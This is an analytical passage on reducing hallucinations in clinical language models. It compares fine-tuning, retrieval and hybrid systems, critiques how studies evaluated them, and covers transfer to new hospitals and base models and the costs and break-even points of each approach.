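Two clinicians wrote 600 questions and answers from published patient-education materials. The team trained an adapter on 450 of them and used the other 150 as a validation set to help decide when to stop training and how to set up retrieval. The retrieval system searched about 360 pages of similar materials and placed 20 passages in the prompt. The paper's hybrid system gave the same passages to the fine-tuned model.

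The test had 150 questions: 100 routine ones, 20 describing emergencies, and 30 unrelated to surgery, which the system was supposed to decline. Three clinical experts judged each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the majority decided whether it was correct.

| Measure | Base model | Fine-tuned | With retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 120 clinical questions | 102 (85%) | 109 (90.8%) | 110 (91.7%) | 116 (96.7%) |
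| Unrelated questions declined, out of 30 | 0 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 92.7% | 91.3% | 97.3% |
| Average hallucination score (1 = none, 5 = severe) | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Average length in words | 562 | 105 | 113 | 145 |

On the clinical questions, only the combined system was significantly better than the base model, and the three adapted systems did not differ significantly from one another. Scores for fine-tuning and retrieval differed by one question, so the study gives no reason to prefer either for accuracy. But it does not show that they are equally good, because a 120-question test could miss a modest difference.

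The published odds ratios and p-values imply that fine-tuning corrected 16 of the base model's 18 wrong answers but introduced 9 new errors on questions the base model had got right. They also imply that retrieval corrected 16 and introduced 8, while combining the two methods corrected 17 and introduced 3. The combination's advantage therefore came mainly from introducing fewer new errors. Because the net gain doesn't show this, hospitals should also check which previously correct answers have changed.

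The combined system also correctly answered every question that retrieval alone got right, plus six more. This difference would be statistically significant on its own, but not after correction for the six comparisons the team made.

#### Problems with the comparison

The base model received only the patient's question. The other three systems also received instructions on how to handle emergencies and decline unrelated questions. This difference explains most of the rise in overall accuracy. Thirty of the fine-tuned model's 37 additional correct responses were refusals of unrelated questions. Giving the base model a short instruction might have achieved much of this improvement without training or retrieval, but the team did not test that.

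The missing instructions probably affected the hallucination scores as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers to all 150 questions by comparing each with a reference answer. An accurate answer to an unrelated question could therefore score badly because the reference called for a refusal. If all 30 of the base model's answers to unrelated questions scored 5, the most extreme case, its average on the clinical questions would be about 1.6. The other systems would average roughly 1.3 to 1.5 if their refusals scored 1. Much of the apparent reduction in hallucinations could therefore come from questions that had nothing to do with surgery. A clinical expert gave similar average scores, so the choice of judge does not explain the difference, but the expert's scores also included the unrelated questions.

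Another problem is that the 30 unrelated questions and 20 emergency questions also appeared, word for word, in the validation set. The models did not train on them, but the team chose its settings partly by how well the systems handled them. The 100 routine questions did not have this problem.

Finally, the reference answers came from the collection that the retrieval system searched, and the training examples came from the same source materials. The test therefore measured agreement with those materials as well as medical accuracy. For example, if hospitals give different but reasonable advice on when to shower after an operation, the base model could lose a point for giving another hospital's advice. Such a test may suit a hospital that wants a system to repeat its own guidance, but its results are weaker evidence that retrieval or fine-tuning corrects medical errors.

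### Adding retrieval to models with medical training

A hospital may start with a model already fine-tuned for medicine. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested whether retrieval still helps such models. The four models, two versions of MedGemma and two of Med42, had between 4 and 70 billion parameters.

Ordinary online retrieval left average accuracy at 67%, the same as without retrieval. A system that retrieved and reasoned in several steps raised it to 75%, and all four models improved. Retrieval could therefore still help medically trained models, depending on how the system used the documents. These results concern accuracy, so they do not show how many of the remaining errors were invented facts.

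*Integrating Fine-Tuning and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Healthcare AI Systems* (2026), a review of systems that use fine-tuning, retrieval or both, finds that fine-tuning works well for standardised tasks such as medical coding, where a model can learn specialised patterns, but may bring little gain on public medical datasets. This is a reason to combine the methods, since a combined system can use fine-tuning for the form of an answer and retrieval for its content.

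### Which method suited which task

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies of diagnosis and decision support. Seventeen used retrieval, seven used fine-tuning and eleven used what Patel and colleagues call hybrid systems.

Fine-tuning did best on narrow tasks with a clear right answer and enough labelled examples. One model found new strokes mentioned in radiology reports with an average sensitivity of 0.918. Another, trained on records from only 350 visits to rural clinics, suggested diagnoses for children about as accurately as paediatricians (87.3% against 91.3%, not a significant difference). But a neural network designed to detect weak heart function was more accurate (89.1%) than a version of GPT-4o trained on 20 electrocardiograms (79.9%).

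Retrieval helped most when an authoritative document covered the question. Adding a European guideline on acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.1% to 92.1% and DeepSeek R1's from 78.9% to 94.7%. In another study, giving a chatbot a curated reading list on trauma radiology raised its accuracy at grading injuries from 48% to 87%.

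Patel and colleagues recommend hybrid systems for complex tasks, such as those that combine images, patient records and guidelines. However, their hybrid category is broad. It includes a stroke system that used fine-tuning with software tools and structured emergency notes, and a liver-cancer system that used retrieval with image analysis and step-by-step prompting. Good results from such systems do not necessarily show that fine-tuning and retrieval work better together.

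The review's recommendations about which method suits which task also come mostly from comparing different studies. Researchers tended to use fine-tuning for classification and retrieval for guideline questions, so the review cannot show how well each method would have done on the other's tasks. The recommendations are sensible given how the methods work, but they need more tests like the Mayo Clinic's, which compared both methods on the same questions. Patel and colleagues judged 25 of the 35 studies to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. The studies differed too much for the team to pool their results.

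Few of the studies reported hallucination rates, and accuracy can be a poor substitute. Patel and colleagues found that retrieval did little to improve the accuracy of some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Retrieval may still reduce these models' hallucinations. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* tested several models on questions about a German guideline on oral and maxillofacial surgery, with and without access to the guideline. Access improved accuracy mainly in the weaker models, but across all models the hallucination rate fell from 42% to 4%. A strong model can reach the right recommendation while adding unsupported details, and removing those details may not change its accuracy score.

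That benchmark relied on an automated judge, but its design improved on the team's original experiment because it compared each model with and without the guideline. In the original experiment, a model with the guideline scored 34% higher than different models without it, and part of that difference could have come from the models themselves.

### When retrieval makes answers worse

Patel and colleagues describe three cases in which retrieval made answers worse. In a test on 2,000 hospital cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate overall without retrieval than with it. The retrieval system searched about 30 million research abstracts, a far less focused collection than a single guideline. In a German emergency department study, retrieval introduced formal errors into 23% of responses, and physicians found the answers of Mixtral, an open model, most useful without retrieval.

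The third case shows that better document preparation and search can reverse the harm. Retrieval initially lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on sleep-medicine cases by 7.1%. The researchers then divided the documents by the headings in their tables of contents and combined keyword search with search by meaning. With these changes, retrieval produced an average gain of 6.1%.

Prabha and colleagues found something similar when setting up their system. It sometimes missed relevant instructions with 10 passages in the prompt, and with 30 the passages were sometimes redundant or contradictory, so they settled on 20. The right number depends on how long and repetitive the passages are, so a hospital has to choose it for its own documents.

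Retrieving other patients' reports carries a further risk, because even an accurate report may not apply to the current patient. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 chest X-rays. They gave reports from either similar or clinically mismatched cases to LLaVA-1.5, a general model that accepts images, and used F1 to score the findings in the reports it generated.

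| What the model received | Clinical F1 | Rate of hallucinations traced to retrieved reports |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.201 | 0.00 |
| X-ray and relevant reports | 0.402 | 0.76 |
| X-ray and mismatched reports | 0.043 | 0.98 |

The model performed far worse with mismatched reports than with none. Relevant reports doubled its F1 score but also led it to copy findings that the current patient did not have. With F1 as the only measure, the relevant reports would have seemed purely beneficial.

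The hallucination rate without retrieval is zero by definition, because there were no retrieved reports to copy. Some findings could match a retrieved report by coincidence. To estimate how often, Idoko and colleagues compared the reports written from the X-ray alone with retrieved reports that the model had never seen. The resulting rate was 0.18, far below the rates with retrieval, so coincidence does not explain most of the effect. However, the base model was weak at reading X-rays, and a stronger one might rely less on other patients' reports.

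These results are consistent with the gains from guidelines and drug inserts, because a guideline describes what doctors should do for patients with a given condition, while another patient's report describes that patient. Deployers testing retrieval should include cases where the search returns the wrong material, because a test with only relevant documents will miss this failure.

### Why published percentages cannot be ranked

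*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* covers 44 studies and gives a percentage range for each type of remedy, under the heading "Reduction in Hallucinations". It is tempting to read its table as a ranking, with human review first and specialised training last. But the review's own text shows that the percentages measure different things:

| Remedy | Range in the review's table | What the text says it measures |
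|---|---|---|
| Human review | 85–95% | Final accuracy |
| Retrieval | 30–50% | Fall in factual errors compared with a model without retrieval |
| Knowledge graphs (databases of linked medical facts) | 25–45% | Fall in hallucinations on specialised medical questions |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke errors) | 20–40% | Improvement in detecting hallucinations |
| Self-reflection | 20–35% | Improvement in factual accuracy |
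| Specialised training | 15–25% | Fall in hallucinations compared with standard training |

The same result can produce very different percentages, depending on the measure. Suppose a remedy raises a model's correct answers from 80 to 90 out of 100. Errors have fallen by 50%, accuracy has risen by 12.5% of its original value, and final accuracy is 90%. If a table mixed these measures, the same remedy could seem about seven times as effective in one row as in another.

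The two ranges also have different baselines. The range for specialised training shows how much one method, contrastive learning, improved on standard training, so it leaves out any benefit or harm from standard training itself. The range for retrieval is relative to a model without retrieval. Comparing the two would be like comparing the whole effect of one drug with the extra effect of a new version of another.

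Red teaming finds errors that developers can then try to fix, so a better detection rate does not by itself reduce the number of errors that reach patients. How well human review works depends on how carefully clinicians check each statement. Readers can infer little about the improvement from a final accuracy of 95% unless they know the accuracy before review.

The review did not pool the results statistically, because the studies used different designs and outcomes, and most gave only qualitative assessments. Seven of the 44 studies were systematic reviews, so the review may count some evidence more than once. Researchers have reported improvements with every approach, but a hospital cannot use these ranges to determine which approach would remove the most errors.

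*Medical LLMs* (Pingua, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning, retrieval and both together in five small models, using 75 medical questions. Retrieval, alone or combined with fine-tuning, generally scored higher than fine-tuning alone. ROUGE-1 measures the share of words in common with the reference answers, which reveals little about hallucination. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.262 after fine-tuning, 0.418 with retrieval and 0.423 with both.

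These scores measure similarity of wording or meaning. "Take 5 mg daily" and "take 50 mg daily" share most of their words, though the second could be a dangerous error, while a correct answer in different words may score poorly. Hegselmann and colleagues found that common automatic scores for patient summaries were poor indicators of faithfulness. Pingua and colleagues also built their search collection from the same dataset they used for fine-tuning, so retrieval could place an answer's original wording directly in the prompt. Retrieval brought the models' answers closer to the reference texts, but this result does not show that it reduced hallucination.

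## Whether gains carry over to new hospitals, tasks and models

A hospital that adopts a published method changes the patients and records it works on. Staff may later use it for another task, and sooner or later the developer will replace the base model. These changes affect the parts of a system differently:

| Part | New hospital | New task | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Keeps its general rules, but local terms and examples may not fit | Usually needs rewriting | Keeps its wording, but the effect may change |
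| Document collection | Keeps national guidelines, but local policies no longer apply | Helps only if it covers the new questions | Stays the same, though the model may use it differently |
| Checker | Keeps its method, but may misread unfamiliar abbreviations | May need new rules on what counts as support | Still works, but may face different errors |
| Tuned parameters | Keep general skills, and also the first hospital's habits | May have lost abilities that the new task needs | Do not fit, so the hospital has to train again |

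These entries follow from how each part works. Direct evidence is plentiful for some of them and scarce for others.

### A new hospital

A fine-tuned model's score at a second hospital can mislead, because the cases there may be easier or harder. It is more informative to compare the model with its base model at both hospitals:

share of the gain kept = (tuned − base at the new hospital) / (tuned − base at the first hospital)

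Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 60% to 85% at the first hospital and from 70% to 80% at the second. The tuned model scores only 5 points lower at the second hospital, but the gain from fine-tuning there is 10 points instead of 25, or 40% as large.

Gains from fine-tuning can also be larger on data from a new institution. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) describes eight models fine-tuned to assign diagnosis codes to German tumour descriptions. All eight improved more on another institution's data than on the original test set, and none produced an invalid code there. The researchers warn that the outside dataset was small and covered a narrow range of diagnoses. The training examples also came from the official code catalogue, which does not vary between hospitals, whereas one hospital's notes contain more local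 habits for a model to learn.

*Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2025) reports that, at a second site, fine-tuning raised the diagnostic accuracy of four models by 16 to 19 percentage points over their untuned versions. Fine-tuning therefore still helped there, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the original gain remained.

*Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025) warns that models fine-tuned on one institution's data can get significantly worse in another health system, and that researchers have no standard way to measure the loss. *FoMoH* (2025) found that a model pretrained on Stanford's patient records did worse at Columbia than the same kind of model pretrained on Columbia's own. Columbia's records averaged 118.4 distinct events per patient per year and Stanford's only 28.6, so the Stanford model was tested on much denser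 records than it was trained on. But it used coded events, and a language model that reads text may transfer better.

A second hospital often has different patients as well as different records. *MedSlice* (2025), a study of models that divide notes into sections, helps to separate the effects of the two. It trained models on notes from a breast cancer centre, then tested them on notes for other cancers at the same institution and on breast cancer notes from the University of California, San Francisco. If a model fails only on the San Francisco notes, the likely cause is how clinicians there write them.

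Prompts can depend on a hospital too. *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (2025) moved prompts for writing liver MRI reports to a second centre in China and tested them on 1,009 reports there. The table gives the results on the paper's credibility score:

| Prompt at the second centre | Kimi-K2 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, unchanged | 0.615–0.673 | 0.651–0.691 |
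| Local terminology, no examples | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Local terminology and 25 local example reports | 0.774 | 0.768 |

Most of DeepSeek-V3's improvement came with the local examples. A prompt with example reports therefore has some of the same weakness as a fine-tuned model, but replacing 25 examples is much easier than retraining the model.

Gains are least likely to carry over when a team writes the prompt around its own notes. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) describes such a prompt for software that removes patients' names and other identifying details. The prompt's advantage persisted but narrowed on a second set of 49 notes, even though they came from the same institution. Nobody has yet tested the prompt at another institution.

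There is less evidence on moving a retrieval system, because the studies described earlier mostly tested each system with documents its designers had chosen. A national guideline or a drug's package insert should be just as useful at another hospital in the same country. Local advice on when to shower after an operation may not apply there, but the model would still repeat it. A checker has a similar problem with abbreviations, because "FGC" can mean different things in different hospitals.

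### Medical training and general models

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that training a model on medical text does not help with every medical task. The study tested seven general models and four medical models on seven tasks from the Med-HALT benchmark.

Three of the tasks test reasoning. The model has to judge whether a suggested answer is right, recognise that none of the options is correct, or notice that a question is nonsense. The other four test memory of PubMed, a database of medical research, for example by giving an article's title and asking for its web address.

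The median share of hallucination-free answers was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open Gemma models, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. Chain-of-thought prompting significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of hallucination-free answers from 87.6% to more than 97%. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, and the rest to other problems such as missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from reasoning ability and broad knowledge rather than narrow medical training.

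The gap of about 25 points is large, but medical training did not necessarily cause it. The medical group includes PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlphaCare, which are built on old Llama models, and the last two have only 13 billion parameters. The general group includes much newer commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small model from 2023 would probably have lost this comparison with or without medical training.

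The memory tasks, such as recalling an article's web address, add to the problem. Web addresses are arbitrary facts, like birthdays, so a larger model is likely to remember more of them. Hospital software could look them up instead.

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), a review that repeats these figures, argues that general ability does not explain the gap. It cites scores on medical exam questions of 88.7% for medical models and 85.2% for general models, a difference that could be due to chance. But a 13-billion-parameter model as old as MedAlpaca is unlikely to score near 88.7%, so the exam scores probably come from other, stronger medical models. If so, they are weak evidence about the models that hallucinated.

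The physicians' findings also depend on the tasks. They reviewed answers about published case reports, and one task was to put the events of a case in order, where timing errors are easy to make. The case reports supplied many of the facts, so the share of errors due to missing knowledge could be higher when a doctor asks a question without supplying a source.

The chain-of-thought result is more favourable than the mixed one that Eryılmaz and colleagues obtained on ordinary medical questions. One reason may be that Med-HALT contains traps, such as questions with no correct option, which a model can detect by working through them. However, more reasoning does not always help with such traps. When Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models in *Medmarks*, results improved on every medical benchmark except PubMedQA and Med-HALT's none-of-the-above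 test.

### Medical models against their own base models

A fairer test compares each medical model with the model it was made from. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) did this for ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models in each pair differed only in the extra medical training. The team chose the best prompt for each model separately and tested whether the differences in scores could be due to chance.

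On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons, significantly worse in 56.7%, and tied in the rest. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), a shorter version of the work, covers seven of the models on exam-style questions, where the medical models won 12.1% of comparisons and lost 38.2%. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, which tested medical data the models had not seen before.

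Most of the medical models learned from research articles, which look very different from a discharge summary full of abbreviations and typing errors. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on the test tasks, the medical models scored an average of 1.6 percentage points higher on exam-style questions but had no such advantage on clinical notes. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own task may therefore gain little by starting from a medical one.

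Newer medical models do better. Warner and colleagues compared 61 models on 30 benchmarks by win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on each benchmark, with a tie counted as half a win. They averaged the win rates across benchmarks, giving larger benchmarks more weight.

| Base model | Win rate | Medical version | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B | 0.378 |
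| Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | MedGemma 27B | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 |

These figures cover questions with answers that software can check. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan-M3 clearly beat its base model, by 0.568 to 0.516.

Some of the gains may come from how the team ran the models. They used each developer's recommended settings, so Gemma ran at a temperature of 1 and MedGemma at 0, which may have favoured MedGemma. Baichuan-M2 also reasons before answering, unlike Qwen2.5. Jeong and colleagues chose prompts separately for each model because they had found that a single fixed prompt can make medical training look more useful than it is.

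The benefit of medical training therefore depends heavily on the model and how it was trained, and such training does not always make a model worse, despite what the results from Kim and colleagues might suggest. Neither comparison counted hallucinations separately. Running Med-HALT on Gemma and MedGemma at the same temperature would measure the effect on hallucination more directly.

### Abilities lost in training

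A model can improve on medical questions and still lose an ability that another task needs. Warner and colleagues gave some models a calculator for medical sums. Baichuan-M3 got 77 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the calculator, and in 96% of those cases it never used the calculator. The team suspects that medical training removed the model's ability to call tools. If so, the loss would be serious in a hospital where the model has to call a search tool to retrieve documents, because fine-tuning would have interfered with a training-free way to reduce errors.

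BioMistral had trouble following the self-review instructions in Med-HEAL, but in *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025) it performed best of several models fine-tuned to assign diagnosis codes. Its F-score was 0.754 across all codes on later records from the same hospital. Assigning codes requires a fixed kind of output, so a model does not need to follow varied instructions.

A model that checks for hallucinations may not need medical fine-tuning. *MedHallu* (2025) tested how well models spot hallucinated answers to medical questions, using 10,000 question-answer pairs. When the prompt included relevant knowledge, general models could outperform medically fine-tuned ones. A checker for clinical notes normally has the transcript or record in its prompt, so a general model is a reasonable choice. In the same study, letting a model answer "not sure" also made its warnings more precise.

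### A new base model

When a developer releases a better model, a hospital cannot simply transfer its old adapter to it. The adapter consists of corrections to matrices in the old model. The new model's matrices may have different dimensions, and even where the dimensions match, the numbers in them have different functions. The hospital can reuse its training examples, but it has to train and test the new model.

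A document collection or a separate checker needs no such retraining. A prompt can also be reused with a new model, but its effect can change a great deal. Omar and colleagues tested models on prompts containing invented medical details. GPT-5 hallucinated more often than GPT-4o without a warning prompt, but much less often than GPT-4o with one. A hospital that compared the two models without the prompt it planned to use could have chosen the wrong one.

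### Adapting a new model through an older clinical one

*Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) presents Cross-Architecture Proxy Tuning (CAPT), a way to reuse earlier clinical training. CAPT runs a new general model alongside an old clinical model and the base model that the clinical one came from. The difference between the two old models shows what the clinical training changed, and CAPT applies that difference to the new model's output.

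At each step, the software takes the new model's 20 most probable next tokens and gives each token i the score

score(i) = log p_new(i) + α[log p_clinical(i) − log p_base(i)]

It then writes the token with the highest score. The team set α to 1. Because the new and old models split text into tokens differently, the software first converts each candidate to text and finds the old models' first token for that text.

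One of the paper's examples is a plan for monitoring a patient with a blood-vessel graft in the forearm. The new model wanted to write "cardiac", but CAPT chose the start of "perfusion", meaning blood flow, which is more relevant. Suppose the new model gave the two tokens probabilities of 0.40 and 0.25. If the clinical model considered "cardiac" half as likely as its base model did and "perfusion" three times as likely, then with α = 1

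cardiac: log(0.40 × 0.5) = log 0.20

perfusion: log(0.25 × 3) = log 0.75

so "perfusion" would win. Where the clinical training made no difference, the new model's own preference would stand.

Ronaghi and colleagues used CAPT to combine Qwen3-30B with MeLLaMA-13B, a clinical model built on Llama 2. CAPT beat Qwen3 alone on 8 of 12 measures across six tasks. A simpler method, which averaged the two models' probabilities, beat Qwen3 alone on only two measures because it also brought in the general weaknesses of MeLLaMA, the older model. The table shows the share of texts that MedVAL, the trained checker described earlier, rated as free of risk.

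| Task | MeLLaMA-13B | Qwen3-30B | CAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plans after procedures | 45.8% | 63.3% | 70.8% |
| Conclusions of radiology reports | 35.0% | 65.0% | 56.7% |
| Summaries of hospital stays | 14.1% | 30.0% | 31.0% |

The method helped with treatment plans but seems to have made results worse in radiology. Each task had about 100 texts, so either change could be due to chance. Two of MedVAL's creators also worked on CAPT.

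Two physicians examined five of the treatment plans and found that CAPT had corrected some real errors. In a plan for a patient recovering from a caesarean section, Qwen3 had recommended early walking to reduce the risk of infection. CAPT correctly changed "infection" to "thromboembolism", a blood clot that travels through the vessels.

But most of the changes concerned the way clinicians write. CAPT had the strongest effect on words for assessments, decisions and uncertainty, and almost none on diagnoses and other medical terms, where the clinical training had barely changed the old model's preferences. It is therefore better suited to carrying over clinical style than to supplying missing facts, and it would also carry over any outdated advice the old model had learned. The team tested only one new model, so it is unclear whether a stronger one would gain anything.

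### Newer general models on health tasks

Replacing the base model can sometimes help as much as medical training. Baichuan-M2, a medically trained version of Qwen2.5, had a win rate of 0.552, compared with 0.500 for Qwen2.5 itself. But Qwen3 30B, a newer general model of similar size that also reasons before answering, reached 0.559. The medical model was still ahead on open-ended tasks, by 0.476 to 0.413. Similarly, when Seethakantha and colleagues tested discharge instructions, Gemma made as few errors with prompting alone as Llama did after preference training.

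The leading commercial models did better still in the tests by Warner and colleagues, although no model was best at everything. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest win rate on questions with checkable answers (0.663), but on open-ended tasks it scored 0.471, well below GPT-5.2 (0.639) and slightly below the much smaller Baichuan-M2. GPT-5.1 narrowly beat the newer GPT-5.2 on the checkable questions.

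*AIPatient Arena* (2026), which tests models in simulated consultations, ranked GPT-5.5 first on three outside datasets and MedGemma in the lower to middle range. The rankings changed little between datasets. Claude 4.0 Sonnet, one of the original 12 models, was not tested on these datasets because it was no longer available. Developers have since released models newer than GPT-5.5, so a hospital will often have to choose a model before anyone has published a clinical test of it.

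High scores can also hide weaknesses. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models, including GPT-5, often still chose the right answers to questions about medical images after the researchers removed the images. Such a model may describe findings that it did not get from the image.

Studies of hallucinations in GPT-5's clinical answers suggest obvious fabrications have become less common but subtler errors remain. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, few of the hallucinations involved nonexistent drugs or references. A more typical error was the model's repeated recommendation of zoledronic acid, a bone-strengthening drug, every six months for three years. That schedule exists for osteoporosis but is not recognised in cancer care. One of the four experts called this a hallucination, and the other three called it incorrect. The researchers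 think an instruction to use only cancer guidelines could have prevented it.

*Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* compared five versions of a system that assigned procedure codes to reports of brain tumour operations. The versions all used GPT-5 but differed in the context added to the prompt. Two produced 105 and 51 hallucinated codes, some of which did not exist, while the other three produced 8, 6 and 2. Because the base model was the same, these large differences came from the added context. A newer model may have more medical knowledge, but the hospital still has to supply its current code list, its local policies and the patient's record.

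## What each route costs

A deployer pays to build a system, run it and keep it up to date. Most of the cost of fine-tuning comes at the start, from the hours clinicians spend writing and checking examples. Retrieval and repeated calls cost less to set up but add to the price of every answer. Which route is cheaper therefore depends on how many questions the system answers before the deployer has to rebuild it.

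### Building

The computing for a small fine-tuning project is cheap. Prabha and colleagues trained on 450 examples for 20 epochs, and each run took 30 to 45 minutes. According to OpenAI's *Pricing*, training GPT-4.1 cost $25 per million tokens in September 2026. If each example has about 250 tokens, the same job would cost

450 × 250 × 20 × $25 / 1,000,000 ≈ $56

Expert time costs far more. In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, students spent a total of 72 hours cleaning 100 patient summaries. Abridge's checker needed more than 50,000 training examples. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* describes a system that sorts messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged each of its 1,280 development examples. At two minutes per judgment, that would take 128 hours, not counting time spent settling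 disagreements.

Retrieval also needs expert time to choose the documents. But the Mayo Clinic team drew its training examples and its search collection from the same materials, so this work would cost about the same on either route. Indexing the team's 360 pages would cost about three cents with one of OpenAI's embedding models, since they probably contain about 250,000 tokens.

### Running costs per question

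The Mayo system placed 20 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each in every prompt, for a total of up to 40,960 tokens. A fine-tuned model used without retrieval doesn't need these passages. The table shows the cost of both designs on GPT-4.1, assuming 500 tokens for the instructions and question and 150 for the answer. The ordinary model costs $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, while a fine-tuned version costs $3 and $12.

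| System | Input tokens per call | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 500 | 0.2 cents |
| Fine-tuned | 500 | 0.3 cents |
| Retrieval | 41,460 | 8.4 cents |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 41,460 | 12.6 cents |
| Retrieval, ten separate samples | 41,460 | 84 cents |
| Retrieval, ten samples with caching | 41,460 | 28 cents |

Generating ten samples multiplies the output text by ten, and the input too if the software sends the prompt each time. Prompt caching reduces the input cost: the service stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. On GPT-4.1, the reused input for the nine repeats costs a quarter of the normal price.

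Caching saves little in ordinary retrieval, because the passages change with each question and only the instructions stay the same. On GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, input costs $10 per million tokens normally, $12.50 when the service stores it and $1 when the service reuses it. Storing a prompt saves money from its second use, but a hospital that stores passages and never reuses them pays 25% extra for them.

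### When fine-tuning pays for itself

The break-even point is

number of questions = (extra cost of training and validation) ÷ (saving per question)

Suppose clinicians cost $150 an hour and write 600 question-and-answer pairs at ten minutes each, which takes 100 hours. They spend another 20 hours checking the tuned model for new errors. With ten trial runs at $56 each, the extra cost is about $18,560. Replacing retrieval with the tuned model saves 8.1 cents per question, so fine-tuning pays for itself after about 230,000 questions. A service that answers 1,000 questions a day would reach that number in almost eight months.

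The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Extra cost | Saving per question | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $18,560 | 8.1 cents | 230,000 |
| Each example takes 5 minutes | $11,060 | 8.1 cents | 137,000 |
| Each example takes 43 minutes, as cleaning a patient summary did | $68,360 | 8.1 cents | 846,000 |
| Three retrainings, each with 30 hours of expert time | $33,740 | 8.1 cents | 417,000 |
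| The whole retrieval prompt comes from the cache | $18,560 | 1.9 cents | 1.0 million |
| Passages have 250 tokens instead of 2,048 | $18,560 | 0.9 cents | 2.1 million |
| Retrieval runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model | $18,560 | 0.5 cents | 3.6 million |

Expert time matters more than retraining frequency here, as long as most of the old examples remain usable. The cost of the retrieval prompt has the largest effect. Using shorter passages raises the break-even point ninefold, and using a cheaper model raises it almost sixteenfold. A hospital would have to test whether either change makes the answers worse.

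Future prices are hard to predict. *Computational paradigms for antimicrobial resistance prediction* cites a price of $60 per million input tokens for GPT-4-32k in July 2024. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* reports that GPT-5 cost $1.25 by December 2025 and suggests that costs could fall by more than half within a year. But in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra cost $10, while GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20. A hospital's bill therefore depends heavily on whether it needs the newest flagship model.

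The formula also assumes that both systems are equally good. In the Mayo test, the most accurate system combined fine-tuning with retrieval. That combination costs more than retrieval both to build and to run, so it never breaks even, and a hospital would have to justify the extra cost by its accuracy.

Small differences in quality can outweigh the token costs. At $150 an hour, two seconds of a clinician's time cost about 8.3 cents. If the tuned model's answers took a clinician two seconds longer to check, perhaps because they came without source passages, the saving would disappear.

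### Which models customers can still fine-tune

Most hospitals can no longer fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI. The company introduced the service in August 2024 but is now winding it down, according to an update to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

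Models tuned through OpenAI's service work only as long as their base models do. OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, along with all their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A hospital that finished tuning GPT-4.1 at the start of December 2026 would have about six weeks to use the tuned model, and would have to ask it more than 5,000 questions a day to recover the cost in the starting case. The newest models on OpenAI's fine-tuning price list date from April 2025, so customers cannot use the service to tune GPT-5 or later models.

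OpenAI announced the shutdown of GPT-4.1 three months in advance, although it normally promises six months' notice for generally available models. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. The Mayo team tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on Google's Vertex AI, but a model tuned there also depends on Google continuing to host it. A hospital that tunes an open-weight model can keep the model and the adapter as long as it has hardware to run them.

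Shutdowns affect training-free systems too. GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after its release, and a hospital that only prompts it will have to test its prompts on a replacement. A hospital whose tuned model shuts down also has to find another model it can tune.

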